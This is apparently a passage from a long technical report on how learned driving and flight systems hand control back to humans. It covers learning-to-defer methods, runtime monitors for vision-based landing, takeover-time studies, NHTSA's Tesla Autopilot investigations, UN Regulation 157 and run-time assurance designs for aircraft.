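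Each deferred case can tire the human, so one decision to defer affects the next. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a system on whole sequences of cases. The simulated human improves during a short warm-up and then gets worse with every case received. In one set of tests, the human began at 70% to 90% accuracy and could eventually drop to between 40% and 50%, while the model stayed at about 65%. A good policy saves the human for cases where the model is weak and gives the model more of the work once the human is tired. The designer sets upper and lower limits on how many cases the human receives. Across several image collections, the system was generally more accurate than four earlier methods when the human received the same share of cases. However, the simulated human's errors did not depend on how hard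 an image was, and the human recovered only between sessions.

A human can also be too busy. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that sends doubtful questions to a queue of experts. Their rule defers a question if the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the loss from using an expert, including the delay to later questions. The longer the queue, the less confident the model has to be to answer by itself. Taking the queue into account mattered a great deal, but only when the experts could not finish each question before the next arrived. The study treats the experts as always right, however late they answer. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) examines how to learn how good each worker is while respecting limits on their workload over time.

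A queue might suit one person supervising several drones that can hover while they wait, but it would not suit an airliner on final approach, where a late answer may be useless.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) addresses control rather than separate questions. Its system compares the expected future cost of human and automatic control, then adds a cost *H* for switching. The human may not act even when stepping in would help, so the model includes a probability *p* that the human will. The human should override the automation only when the advantage of human control is at least *H* ÷ *p*. This means the advantage must be twice as large for a person who intervenes half the time as for one who always does. The method had lower costs than either purely human or purely automatic control when holding the height of a small drone,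 but nobody has yet measured *p* for real operators.

### Recognising an edge case

All of these rules depend on the model's estimated chance of error, which is least reliable in edge cases. Vision-based landing is a useful test case. A camera system finds the runway in an image, locates features such as its corners, and calculates the aircraft's position from them. It could work without satellite navigation or radio beams from the ground, but an error in finding the runway carries through to the calculated position.

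#### Calibrated confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When it gives answers about runway images with 90% confidence, about 90% of those answers should be correct. Calibration is a property of the whole group of answers, so it does not identify which 10% are wrong.

In a landing system, the uncertainty also affects how much weight the camera's position estimate receives. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a filter that combines this estimate with other sensor data according to their uncertainty. If the camera's uncertainty is too small, the filter gives a bad estimate too much weight. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adds a way to reject faulty outputs, adapted from satellite navigation, where a receiver checks whether redundant measurements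 agree. This can catch an inconsistent output even if its stated confidence is high, but it helps less against errors that agree with each other. Voting among an airliner's airspeed sensors has the same weakness when several probes ice up together.

#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to a model's answers based on its past errors. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, a study with authors from Airbus, applied it to the box that a network draws around the runway. The method has four steps:

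1. Run the trained network on calibration images in which the runway's true position is known.
2. Measure how far each side of the predicted box would have to move to contain the whole runway.
3. Choose margins large enough to have worked for a set share of those images.
4. Enlarge every new box by the same margins.

The result comes with a guarantee:

*P(the enlarged box contains the whole runway) ≥ 1 − α*

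The designer chooses α, the tolerated rate of failure. Zouzou and colleagues set it at 0.3, which guarantees that the box contains the whole runway at least 70% of the time, and achieved between 74% and 77%. The excess probably arises because they combined the four sides cautiously, allowing each side only a quarter of the permitted failures. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side. A box that misses part of the runway up to 30% of the time would be no use on its own for landing, and a smaller α requires a larger box.

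The guarantee holds on average over all images, so it can hold even if the system always fails on one group of them. Suppose 5% of the images show fog, and the enlarged box misses part of the runway in every one of those. If the box contains the whole runway in 74% of the clear images, the overall rate is still just over 70% and the guarantee holds, but the rate is zero on an approach flown entirely in fog.

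The guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images in the way that one random sample resembles another, and on that day they do not. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention robust versions of the method that can tolerate some changes, but the designer still has to decide beforehand what kinds of change to allow for. Calibrated confidence and selective-risk targets have the same weakness because they also rely on past data.

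This form of conformal prediction is also a poor trigger for a handback. It enlarges every box by the same number of pixels, or by the same percentage, so the margin is no wider for a strange image than for an ordinary one. To decide when to defer, the system would need margins that widen for harder images, or a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

#### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried three such checks on a runway detector. They call the checks monitors of the operational design domain, of out-of-distribution data and of the model's scope.

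| What the monitor checks | How it works for runway detection | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Position and attitude are within set limits, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 10 degrees of bank | Fog, blur or a camera fault, none of which changes the aircraft's position |
| Unfamiliar input | Brightness, saturation, amount of edges and a measure of randomness are within the range seen in training | A strange object in an image of ordinary brightness, or an error on a familiar image |
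| The model's behaviour | Values inside the network resemble those from correct detections in training | Errors that produce normal-looking internal values |

Only the last of these checks for signs of an error. Unfamiliarity is a rough proxy for error, because a network may handle some unfamiliar images well and fail on familiar ones. The thresholds for brightness and the other properties control roughly how many ordinary images the monitor rejects, but they do not limit how many wrong detections it accepts.

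Even the operating conditions were hard to establish. Dario and colleagues defined them to include clear daylight and no fog, but the images had no weather records, so their monitor checked only position and attitude. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images fell within the position and attitude limits, and the team removed the rest before training. Otherwise, many images from outside the intended conditions would have counted as familiar.

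Dario and colleagues judge a monitor by how many dangerous outputs it catches, how many it misses and how many good ones it rejects. Rejecting good outputs is especially harmful if each rejection leads to a handback. Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects 1% of images, and the system hands over after any rejection. If the errors were independent, an approach with 100 images would have a 63% chance of a needless handback. Successive images look alike, so the true figure would be lower, but a designer would probably still make the system wait for several rejections in a row, which would leave the pilot less time to prepare.

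### The same pilot, prepared and interrupted

In an invented example, a monitor flags a case that the model gets wrong 8% of the time. A prepared human gets it wrong 3% of the time, but a human who is suddenly interrupted gets it wrong 15% of the time.

A learning-to-defer system needs the human's answers as training data. People usually give those answers while working only on that task, so the system learns a human error rate of 3%. Its own error rate is 8%, so it defers. In use, the human is busy with something else when the request arrives, and errs 15% of the time.

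| Out of 1,000 flagged cases | Errors |
|---|---|
| The model keeps control | 80 |
| The system defers, as its training data predict | 30 |
| The system defers, as it happens | 150 |

Deferring looks as if it will prevent 50 errors but causes 70 more. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the 3% estimate is correct for the people who supplied it. The surrogate loss does not cause the problem either.

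If the system can estimate the probability *q* that the human is prepared, the human's expected error is 3% × *q* + 15% × (1 − *q*). This is lower than the system's 8% only when *q* is more than about 58%, so the system should keep control when *q* is below that.

The system can also make the human readier by giving a warning. Suppose the human's error after *w* seconds of warning is:

*Human error = 3% + 12% × e^(−w/10)*

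The human's error rate starts at 15% with no warning and approaches 3% as the warning gets longer. The system then defers if that rate is below 8% after the available warning, which requires about nine seconds of warning.

But the model has to keep flying during those seconds, and it may fail before the human takes over. Suppose its 8% risk is spread evenly over a one-minute event, and the human's risk after taking over does not depend on how much of the event remains.

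| Warning | Human's error after taking over | Total error, including the model's during the warning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 15.0% | Keep control |
| 5 seconds | 10.3% | 10.9% | Keep control |
| 10 seconds | 7.4% | 8.6% | Keep control |
| 20 seconds | 4.6% | 7.2% | Warn, then defer |
| 30 seconds | 3.6% | 7.5% | Warn, then defer |

The break-even point moves from nine seconds to about twelve and a half. The best warning time is a little over 20 seconds, and even then deferring saves less than one percentage point, compared with the five that the original rule predicted. With a longer warning, the harm from leaving the model in control outweighs the benefit of giving the human more time to prepare.

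The right decision also changes if the model underestimates its own error. If fog raises its real error rate to 20% while its confidence still implies 8%, even the interrupted human, with a 15% error rate, is the better choice, and a rule that keeps the model in control will do harm. The system therefore still needs to recognise edge cases, even with a corrected estimate of human error.

The smooth curve is the most doubtful part of the example. In experiments, startle fades within about half a minute, but a misunderstanding of the situation can last much longer. A warning that does not explain the problem may leave the human's error well above 3%. Conditions that are difficult for the model may also make the task harder for the human, whether or not the human is prepared.

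### Does any published method count warning time?

No published method appears to combine a learned estimate of the model's error with measurements of how human error varies with warning time, though several include part of what is needed.

The closest design is one for cars, described in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016). The car can drive itself only on certain roads, so it has to alert the driver before leaving them. Its decision process tracks the time remaining, the last message it sent and the driver's likely state, which it estimates from imperfect sensors. At each step it can send another message or abort. The car uses the resulting chance of a successful transfer when choosing its route, so it can avoid a handover that is likely to fail. Wray and colleagues tested the combined system on road maps of ten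 cities.

In this design, however, the length of the warning affects only whether the transfer succeeds, not the model of how the driver drives afterward. If a driver takes the wheel in time but misunderstands the situation, the transfer still counts as a success. The design also assumes that the car can always abort safely by pulling over.

Methods that penalize switching are less specific. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) adds a penalty for switching between a human and a machine driver. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives each expert a known consultation penalty, which is added to the expected error. In the invented example, a penalty of 12 percentage points would correct the decision for the interrupted human, but it would also stop the system from deferring to the prepared one. To work for both, the penalty would have to shrink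 as the warning gets longer.

The method of Mou and colleagues could be extended to do this. They note that their time variable could describe the human's current state instead of a position in the sequence. It could therefore include the seconds since a warning and what the human was doing when it came. *Autonomous Vehicles that Alert Humans to Take-Over Controls* (Rangesh, Deo and colleagues, 2021) uses real-world data to model a driver's state and choose when and under what conditions to transfer control.

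Learned systems lack training data from people who have been interrupted. To collect it for a landing system, researchers would have to give pilots the same flagged approaches in a simulator with different amounts of warning, while the pilots were busy with something else, and record how often they made mistakes. Pilots who know that a handback is coming are already partly prepared, so each could supply only a few realistic responses, whereas image classifiers learn from thousands.

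## What happens when learned driving and flying systems hand control to people?

Most evidence on learned systems that hand control to people comes from roads, where millions of cars use neural networks to interpret camera images. Engineers classify these cars by how much the driver must do. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout, roughly as a pilot monitors an autopilot. At Level 3, the driver may do something else, such as watch a film, until the car signals that they need to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no driver on the roads and in the conditions it was built for.

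### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car.

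Many of the studies tested the same task under two conditions, which lets the effect of each condition be estimated separately.

| Condition compared | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
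| Reading or watching something, hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Any takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of request each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

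The largest effect of time was that drivers with more of it took longer to take over, probably because they could look around first. Across all the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. A slow response can therefore come from a careful driver or a confused one, and Zhang and colleagues wanted future experiments to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

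Drivers take over faster with practice, which suggests that experiments overstate their ability. A driver who took control ten minutes earlier responds a second faster the next time, but an owner whose car rarely hands back control may respond each time as if it were the first. Pilots also respond more slowly to unexpected failures.

Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), two of the researchers point out that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the average, and that collisions come from these outliers. Conditions with longer average times also had a much wider spread of times (the correlation between the two was 0.82). If designers allow only the average time, many drivers will have too little.

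### Touching the controls and regaining control

These studies measure takeover time up to the driver's first action, so a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane would record a good time. Martens and Zhang stress that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. Researchers have measured takeover quality by collisions, hard braking or drifting within the lane, for example, but have not settled on a standard set of measures, which makes their results hard to combine.

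Drivers take far longer to regain steady control than to put their hands back on the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study at the University of Leeds, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. Even then, a driver can hold the lane without having noticed a stopped lorry ahead. On Air France 447, the pilot flying had his hand on the sidestick within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, but the crew never identified the stall.

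Real crashes also show that drivers can have their hands on the wheel without paying attention. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined detailed data from 43 crashes of Teslas using driver assistance. In 37 of them, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

### Less than a second before impact

Those 43 crashes were part of an investigation that NHTSA opened in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at accident scenes. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

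NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers sixteen crashes with first responder or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. The collision warning sounded in most crashes, but only immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half.

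A driver who had looked away could not have used that last second to avoid the collision. Even in urgent simulator tests, where participants often knew a takeover was coming at some point, people took more than two seconds on average just to begin acting.

NHTSA gave no reason for the disengagements. Some readers concluded that Autopilot switches itself off to escape blame, but other explanations are at least as plausible, such as emergency braking taking over or the driver braking at the last instant. Switching off would not keep a crash out of the federal count either, because manufacturers must report any crash in which a driver-assist system was active at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, according to The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems*.

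The finding also does not show that disengaging Autopilot caused the crashes. The cars had been driving towards stationary vehicles for several seconds, and one more second of it would probably have changed little. The more serious failure came earlier, when neither the car nor the driver responded to a hazard in plain view.

NHTSA had detailed data on the drivers in eleven of the sixteen crashes. All eleven had their hands on the wheel, and none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine received no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before impact, and four of those received none at all during that period of Autopilot use. The car's test for attention mostly checked for hands on the wheel, so these drivers passed it.

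### The recall and what followed

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes initially alleged to involve Autopilot use. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (NHTSA, 2024) describes 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, killing 14 people in total. In 109 of these, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. In a set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

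Another 111 crashes followed a partial disengagement, in which the driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, apparently without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving at speed. NHTSA looked closely at 55 of these crashes and found that 43 happened within five seconds of the override. The autopilot on Aeroflot 593 partially disengaged in much the same way.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak check on drivers' attention with a system that would operate almost anywhere. Autosteer also resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and switched off when they succeeded, which turned an ordinary correction into a handback. The competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer, then resumed by themselves. Discouraging small corrections is a poor way to keep drivers involved.

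Nobody knows exactly how often cars on Autopilot crash, or how often drivers take over successfully. Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police.

Tesla had already agreed in December 2023 to recall about two million cars and strengthen the controls on Autopilot. But crashes continued, and on the day NHTSA closed its first investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) lists 20 crashes and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily undo it. By January 2026, Tesla had applied the remedy to nearly 99% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

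A later investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more capable system, which also requires constant supervision. FSD relies on cameras alone, and glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. Tesla therefore added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that an updated version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

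In March 2026, NHTSA raised this inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, a stage that usually comes before a possible recall, as Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) explains. In July, it wrote to Tesla that the drivers may not have known that conditions had become too difficult for FSD or that they needed to intervene. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026) asks Tesla for four intervals:

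- from when the obstruction first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- from recognition until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages.

Takeover studies begin with the alert, so they leave out the time the system takes to detect a problem. If the car takes six seconds to detect an edge case such as fog and the hazard is seven seconds away, even the fastest driver in the experiments would have trouble avoiding it.

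The inquiry was still open in early December 2026. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further US deaths in crashes where companies' filings listed one of the two systems as engaged. Redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn from them, and an engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash.

### Ten seconds, then a stop

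United Nations Regulation 157 instead requires the car to keep driving, and to cope with failures, until the driver has taken over. It covers Level 3 cars that keep to their lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The rule has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it, not including the United States.

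When the car can no longer continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) then sets out a sequence:

| Time since the demand began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Alert the driver, stop any film or other entertainment on its own screens, and keep driving |
| No later than 4 seconds | Make the alert more insistent |
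| No earlier than 10 seconds, if the driver has not taken over | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| During the manoeuvre | Switch on the hazard lights and slow to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared |

The car stops in the safest place it can reach. That may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes by itself, and otherwise it is the car's own lane. The car will not drive off again without the driver's input, and the driver must restart the engine before reactivating the system.

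The ten seconds are the minimum time the car must normally wait for the driver to respond before it begins the minimal risk manoeuvre. They are often called a minimum warning time, but they do not guarantee ten seconds' warning before danger. For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs at least another 160 to stop at that rate of braking, so the demand would have to come more than half a kilometre ahead unless the car slowed down while waiting. For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings, the demand comes when the system detects the event. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, it may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre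 at once.

The regulation also requires the car to monitor more than the driver's hands. The car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it gives a warning and, no more than 15 seconds later, demands that the driver take over. The system must also be designed so that the driver is in control of the steering when switching it off.

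Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, and one earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss judged it adequate. Another concluded that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver. But the car's responsibility ends if the driver takes the wheel after three seconds, even if the driver hasn't worked out why the alarm sounded. The regulation ensures that somebody or something is driving, which Autopilot's last-second disengagements did not, but it does not require any check that the driver understands the road ahead.

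### Cars with no driver to call on

A driverless taxi has to reach a safe state without help from its passengers. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified them (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In June, a UN forum had adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and, according to UN News (2026), keep monitoring and reporting their performance once the cars are on the road.

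Stopping is the usual fallback, but it depends on the car correctly classifying what has happened. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The manoeuvre was meant to reduce risk, but staying still would have been much safer.

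Other companies, including Waymo, let a car ask a remote worker for advice while the car keeps control of its steering and brakes. This avoids handing the controls to somebody with a delayed and partial view of the road, but it can fail when many cars need help at once. Tech Newsday's *Tesla Vehicles On Autopilot Crash More Than Rivals?* notes in a news summary that Waymo temporarily suspended its San Francisco taxi service in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo explained that its cars could treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked for confirmation, and that a surge of these requests had delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Saketos and colleagues had modelled this kind of overloaded queue for experts' help.

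Neither fallback helps if the car does not detect its own error. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools. The allegation is unproven and involves no crashes, but if a car fails to detect a speed limit, nothing prompts it to stop or call for advice.

### Learned controllers in the air

There is much less evidence from flight, and most of it comes from military tests. The best-known test aircraft is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. From December 2022, researchers working with DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it to test software that had learned air combat by trial and error in simulation. In September 2023, the software flew mock dogfights against a human pilot in an F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could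 switch the software off.

DARPA reported in 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to take control during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the software could fly hard manoeuvres near another aircraft within the limits of the tests. It is almost no evidence about handbacks, since none took place. The researchers had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the programme, so the dogfights came after much correction.

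Safety pilots are also very well placed to take over. They know that the software is experimental, study beforehand what it might do, and watch it so that they can stop it. Airline pilots six hours into a routine flight have none of these advantages. A fairer test would use ordinary crews who did not expect to take over, and would score what they understood as well as how they flew. No one appears to have published results from such a test for an airliner.

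### From the road to the cockpit

Takeover times measured on roads cannot simply be applied to aircraft. If the driver ignores a takeover request, a Level 3 car will normally stop within half a minute. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, so its nearest equivalents to this minimal risk manoeuvre are holding level flight, as Airbus's upgraded autopilot can, and landing automatically, as Garmin's Autoland does. Both require the aircraft to have enough working sensors and controls to fly safely.

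In cruise, a crew usually has more time than a driver because the aircraft is rarely within ten seconds of hitting anything and needs few corrections when well trimmed. Air France 447 flew for 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnect and the long stall warning, several times longer than any Autopilot driver had before a collision. Crews lose this extra time near the ground, or when the autopilot has been counteracting a roll, as at Roselawn.

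Airliners also carry a second trained pilot, so one can fly while the other works out what has failed. Few drivers have any training in taking over from automation, and a passenger can seldom help. But if the pilot flying makes a mistake, the second pilot has to notice it and persuade the first to act on it, which the monitoring pilot on Air France 447 could not do.

The findings about attention apply to flying better than the takeover times do. Having hands on the control wheel is no better a sign that a pilot understands the situation than having hands on the steering wheel is for a driver, and both Aeroflot 593 and the Autosteer crashes show how easily people miss a partial disengagement. The delay before a system detects a problem may matter even more for learned systems in aircraft. On Air France 447, a simple comparison of airspeeds detected the fault within about a second. A camera-based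 landing system in gradually thickening fog has no such clear threshold. By the time it detects that its view of the runway is no longer good enough, the aircraft may be too low to give the pilots the ten seconds a driver would get.

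## How should a learned flight system hand back control?

A learned flight system could hand back control early, while the aircraft still has wide safety margins. It could also withdraw in steps, pass control first to a simpler controller, or be designed never to depend on an unready human. Designers can combine these approaches, and a simpler controller makes the others easier because it gives the pilots time.

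### The case for each approach

An early handback gives the pilot a flyable aircraft and time to think. The FAA already favours an early alert for problems that build up gradually, such as uneven ice. Some evidence also comes from simulator trials in which one pilot flew an Airbus A350 alone while the other rested. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for EASA, reports that when a passenger fell ill, pilots who called their colleague back early had a lower workload than those who waited, though the trials were too small for firm conclusions. But early handbacks cause more false alarms, because the first signs of trouble are the least reliable, and pilots may stop taking frequent requests seriously.

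A system can instead give up its tasks one at a time. Airbus's upgraded autopilot does this as air data fail, losing automatic landing first and eventually keeping only level flight and heading. Authority can also shift continuously. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that mixes a pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre. The pilot has full control when the aircraft is far from any limit, and the backup's share grows as the aircraft nears one. Gradual handback avoids a sudden jump in workload, but pilots can miss a partial withdrawal, as on Aeroflot 593, so each step needs its own announcement. Pilots may also struggle to predict what an input will do if their share of control keeps changing.

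The idea of a simpler backup controller dates from the late 1990s. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to work by Seto and by Sha, who described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". A learned controller that is too complicated to verify can still be used, because a simple, verified one takes over if it misbehaves. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

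The most demanding approach is never to depend on an unprepared human. Regulation 157 comes close to this for cars, and Zon and Roelen apply the same principle to airliners with one pilot at the controls. If that pilot collapses, the automation must keep the aircraft safe until the resting pilot takes over. This approach fits the evidence on startle and surprise best, but the machine has to keep flying despite the fault that made a handback necessary.

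### How run-time assurance works

Engineers call the arrangement with a backup controller run-time assurance. The main standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the standards organisation ASTM wrote with drones in mind. It works as follows:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data. It rejects impossible values, such as a heading of 400 degrees, and checks whether separate measurements are consistent with each other.
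2. A safety monitor continuously compares the aircraft's behaviour, the learned controller's commands, or both, with a trigger threshold.
3. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, a switch connects the backup controller. The threshold lies inside the real safety limits, which leaves time to detect the problem, switch and recover.
4. The backup steers the aircraft back within the threshold, or at least keeps it inside the safety limits.
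5. The monitor may reconnect the learned controller once its behaviour is acceptable again. Designers should prevent rapid switching back and forth, as in adaptive automation.

The switch must connect exactly one controller at a time, without causing a harmful transient. The arrangement protects the aircraft only when the monitor can detect the problem and the backup can handle it. Suppose a landing system's backup abandons the approach and needs 100 feet of height to do so safely. Below 100 feet, the aircraft has no protection, however good the monitor is. ASTM's standard does not allow designers to use the system below that height.

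According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and backup must also meet the level of assurance required for the learned controller's task. The backup may do less than the learned controller, for example by abandoning a landing instead of completing it.

Designers still have to decide where to put the threshold. Singletary and colleagues do this by repeatedly predicting what would happen if the backup took over now and flew for the next *T* seconds:

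*Margin = the smaller of (the least clearance from any limit during those T seconds) and (the clearance inside a known safe condition at the end of them)*

The backup can still save the aircraft as long as the margin is not negative. If an aircraft is in a dive 2,000 feet above its minimum height and the backup would lose 1,500 feet while pulling out, the margin is 500 feet, provided the aircraft ends up comfortably in level flight.

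Singletary and colleagues tested their software on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that had earlier flown the mock dogfights. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the software kept the aircraft within limits on g, height and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. The tests show that the method works on a fast jet, but because a human was flying, they don't show how it would work when a neural network makes mistakes.

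Collins Aerospace tested a monitor on a neural network that steers an aircraft while taxiing. When engineers simulated a defect in the network, the monitor intervened to keep the system safe. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a similar design for avoiding other aircraft, in which a selector chooses between a neural network's plan and a backup planner's. Mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network had found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor could catch this kind of error even if nobody had found it in advance.

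ASTM's standard allows a human to be the backup, but it requires the backup to have its output ready when the monitor selects it and to use only data that have passed the checks. The safety pilots on the X-62A came close to meeting these conditions, but an airline pilot who has just been startled does not meet them. This is a good reason to put an automatic backup between the learned system and the crew.

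### When the monitor and the backup share a bad sensor

Run-time assurance protects against a faulty controller better than against faulty data. In ASTM's design, the monitor and the backup get data from the same input manager. If ice causes a falsely low airspeed reading that passes the checks, the monitor wrongly detects a stall and switches to the backup, even though the learned controller may have been flying correctly. The backup then lowers the nose because it has the same false reading. If the reading is falsely high, the monitor may not react at all.

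The standard allows monitors to use different methods and inputs from one another, but does not require it. Consistency checks would catch some false readings. If the indicated speed dropped by 175 knots in three seconds, a correct reading would mean the aircraft was slowing at about 3 g, and the inertial units would show that it was not. Slow icing is much harder to catch, because each small change in the reading is plausible.

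A safer solution is a backup controller that doesn't need the suspect sensor. Air France 447 lost its airspeed data, but its attitude data remained valid, so a backup could have held the wings level with a steady pitch and thrust. On West Air Sweden 294, the same backup could have caused a crash if it had taken its attitude data from the faulty inertial unit.

### What a handback should contain

The pilot will eventually have to take over from the learned controller or its backup. The table lists five things the pilot should receive along with control, and shows whether each has been tested, is required by a rule, or is only a proposal.

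| What the pilot should receive | Tested? | Required by a rule? | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before control passes | Yes, mostly in driving simulators | For Level 3 cars; FAA guidance asks for it on airliners when a problem builds up | A set minimum warning time for airliners |
| A stable, trimmed aircraft | Yes, in certification tests of disengagements | Partly, since 25.1329 limits transients | Holding the aircraft steady until the pilot is ready |
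| The reason, in terms of the aircraft's state | Not as part of a handback | Partly, since alerts must help crews identify the problem | A message that also says which data the pilot can trust |
| Removal of doubtful guidance | Not in a comparison of crews | No; FAA guidance says invalid flight director bars should disappear | Keeping the bars off until a pilot restores them |
| Confirmation that someone has taken over | In cars, as a check for driver input | For Level 3 cars | The same for airliners |

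Nobody appears to have tested all five together with an airline crew that was not expecting a handback.

The reason for the handback needs the most translation into terms a pilot can use. A neural network may disengage because an image looks unfamiliar, but a pilot can't work out from that where the aircraft is. "Runway position uncertain, aircraft left of centreline" would be more useful. On Air France 447, the message could have been "Airspeed unreliable, attitude valid, holding level". Such messages should be short, since constant explanations hindered the aviators in Vogl's experiment.

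It is also hard to confirm that a pilot has taken over, because a pilot with a hand on the sidestick may only be reacting to a noise. The system could keep flying until a pilot presses a button and announces that they have control, as pilots already do when handing over to each other. This would prevent a gap like the 55 seconds on Kenya Airways 507 when nobody was flying. But pilots must still be able to take control immediately if the system is wrong, and pressing a button does not prove that they understand the situation.

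### A time budget for Air France 447

The first 46 seconds of the Air France 447 emergency show how much difference a steadier handback might have made. The right-hand column of the table describes a hypothetical system that keeps the wings level and holds cruise pitch and thrust for 60 seconds after the alarm.

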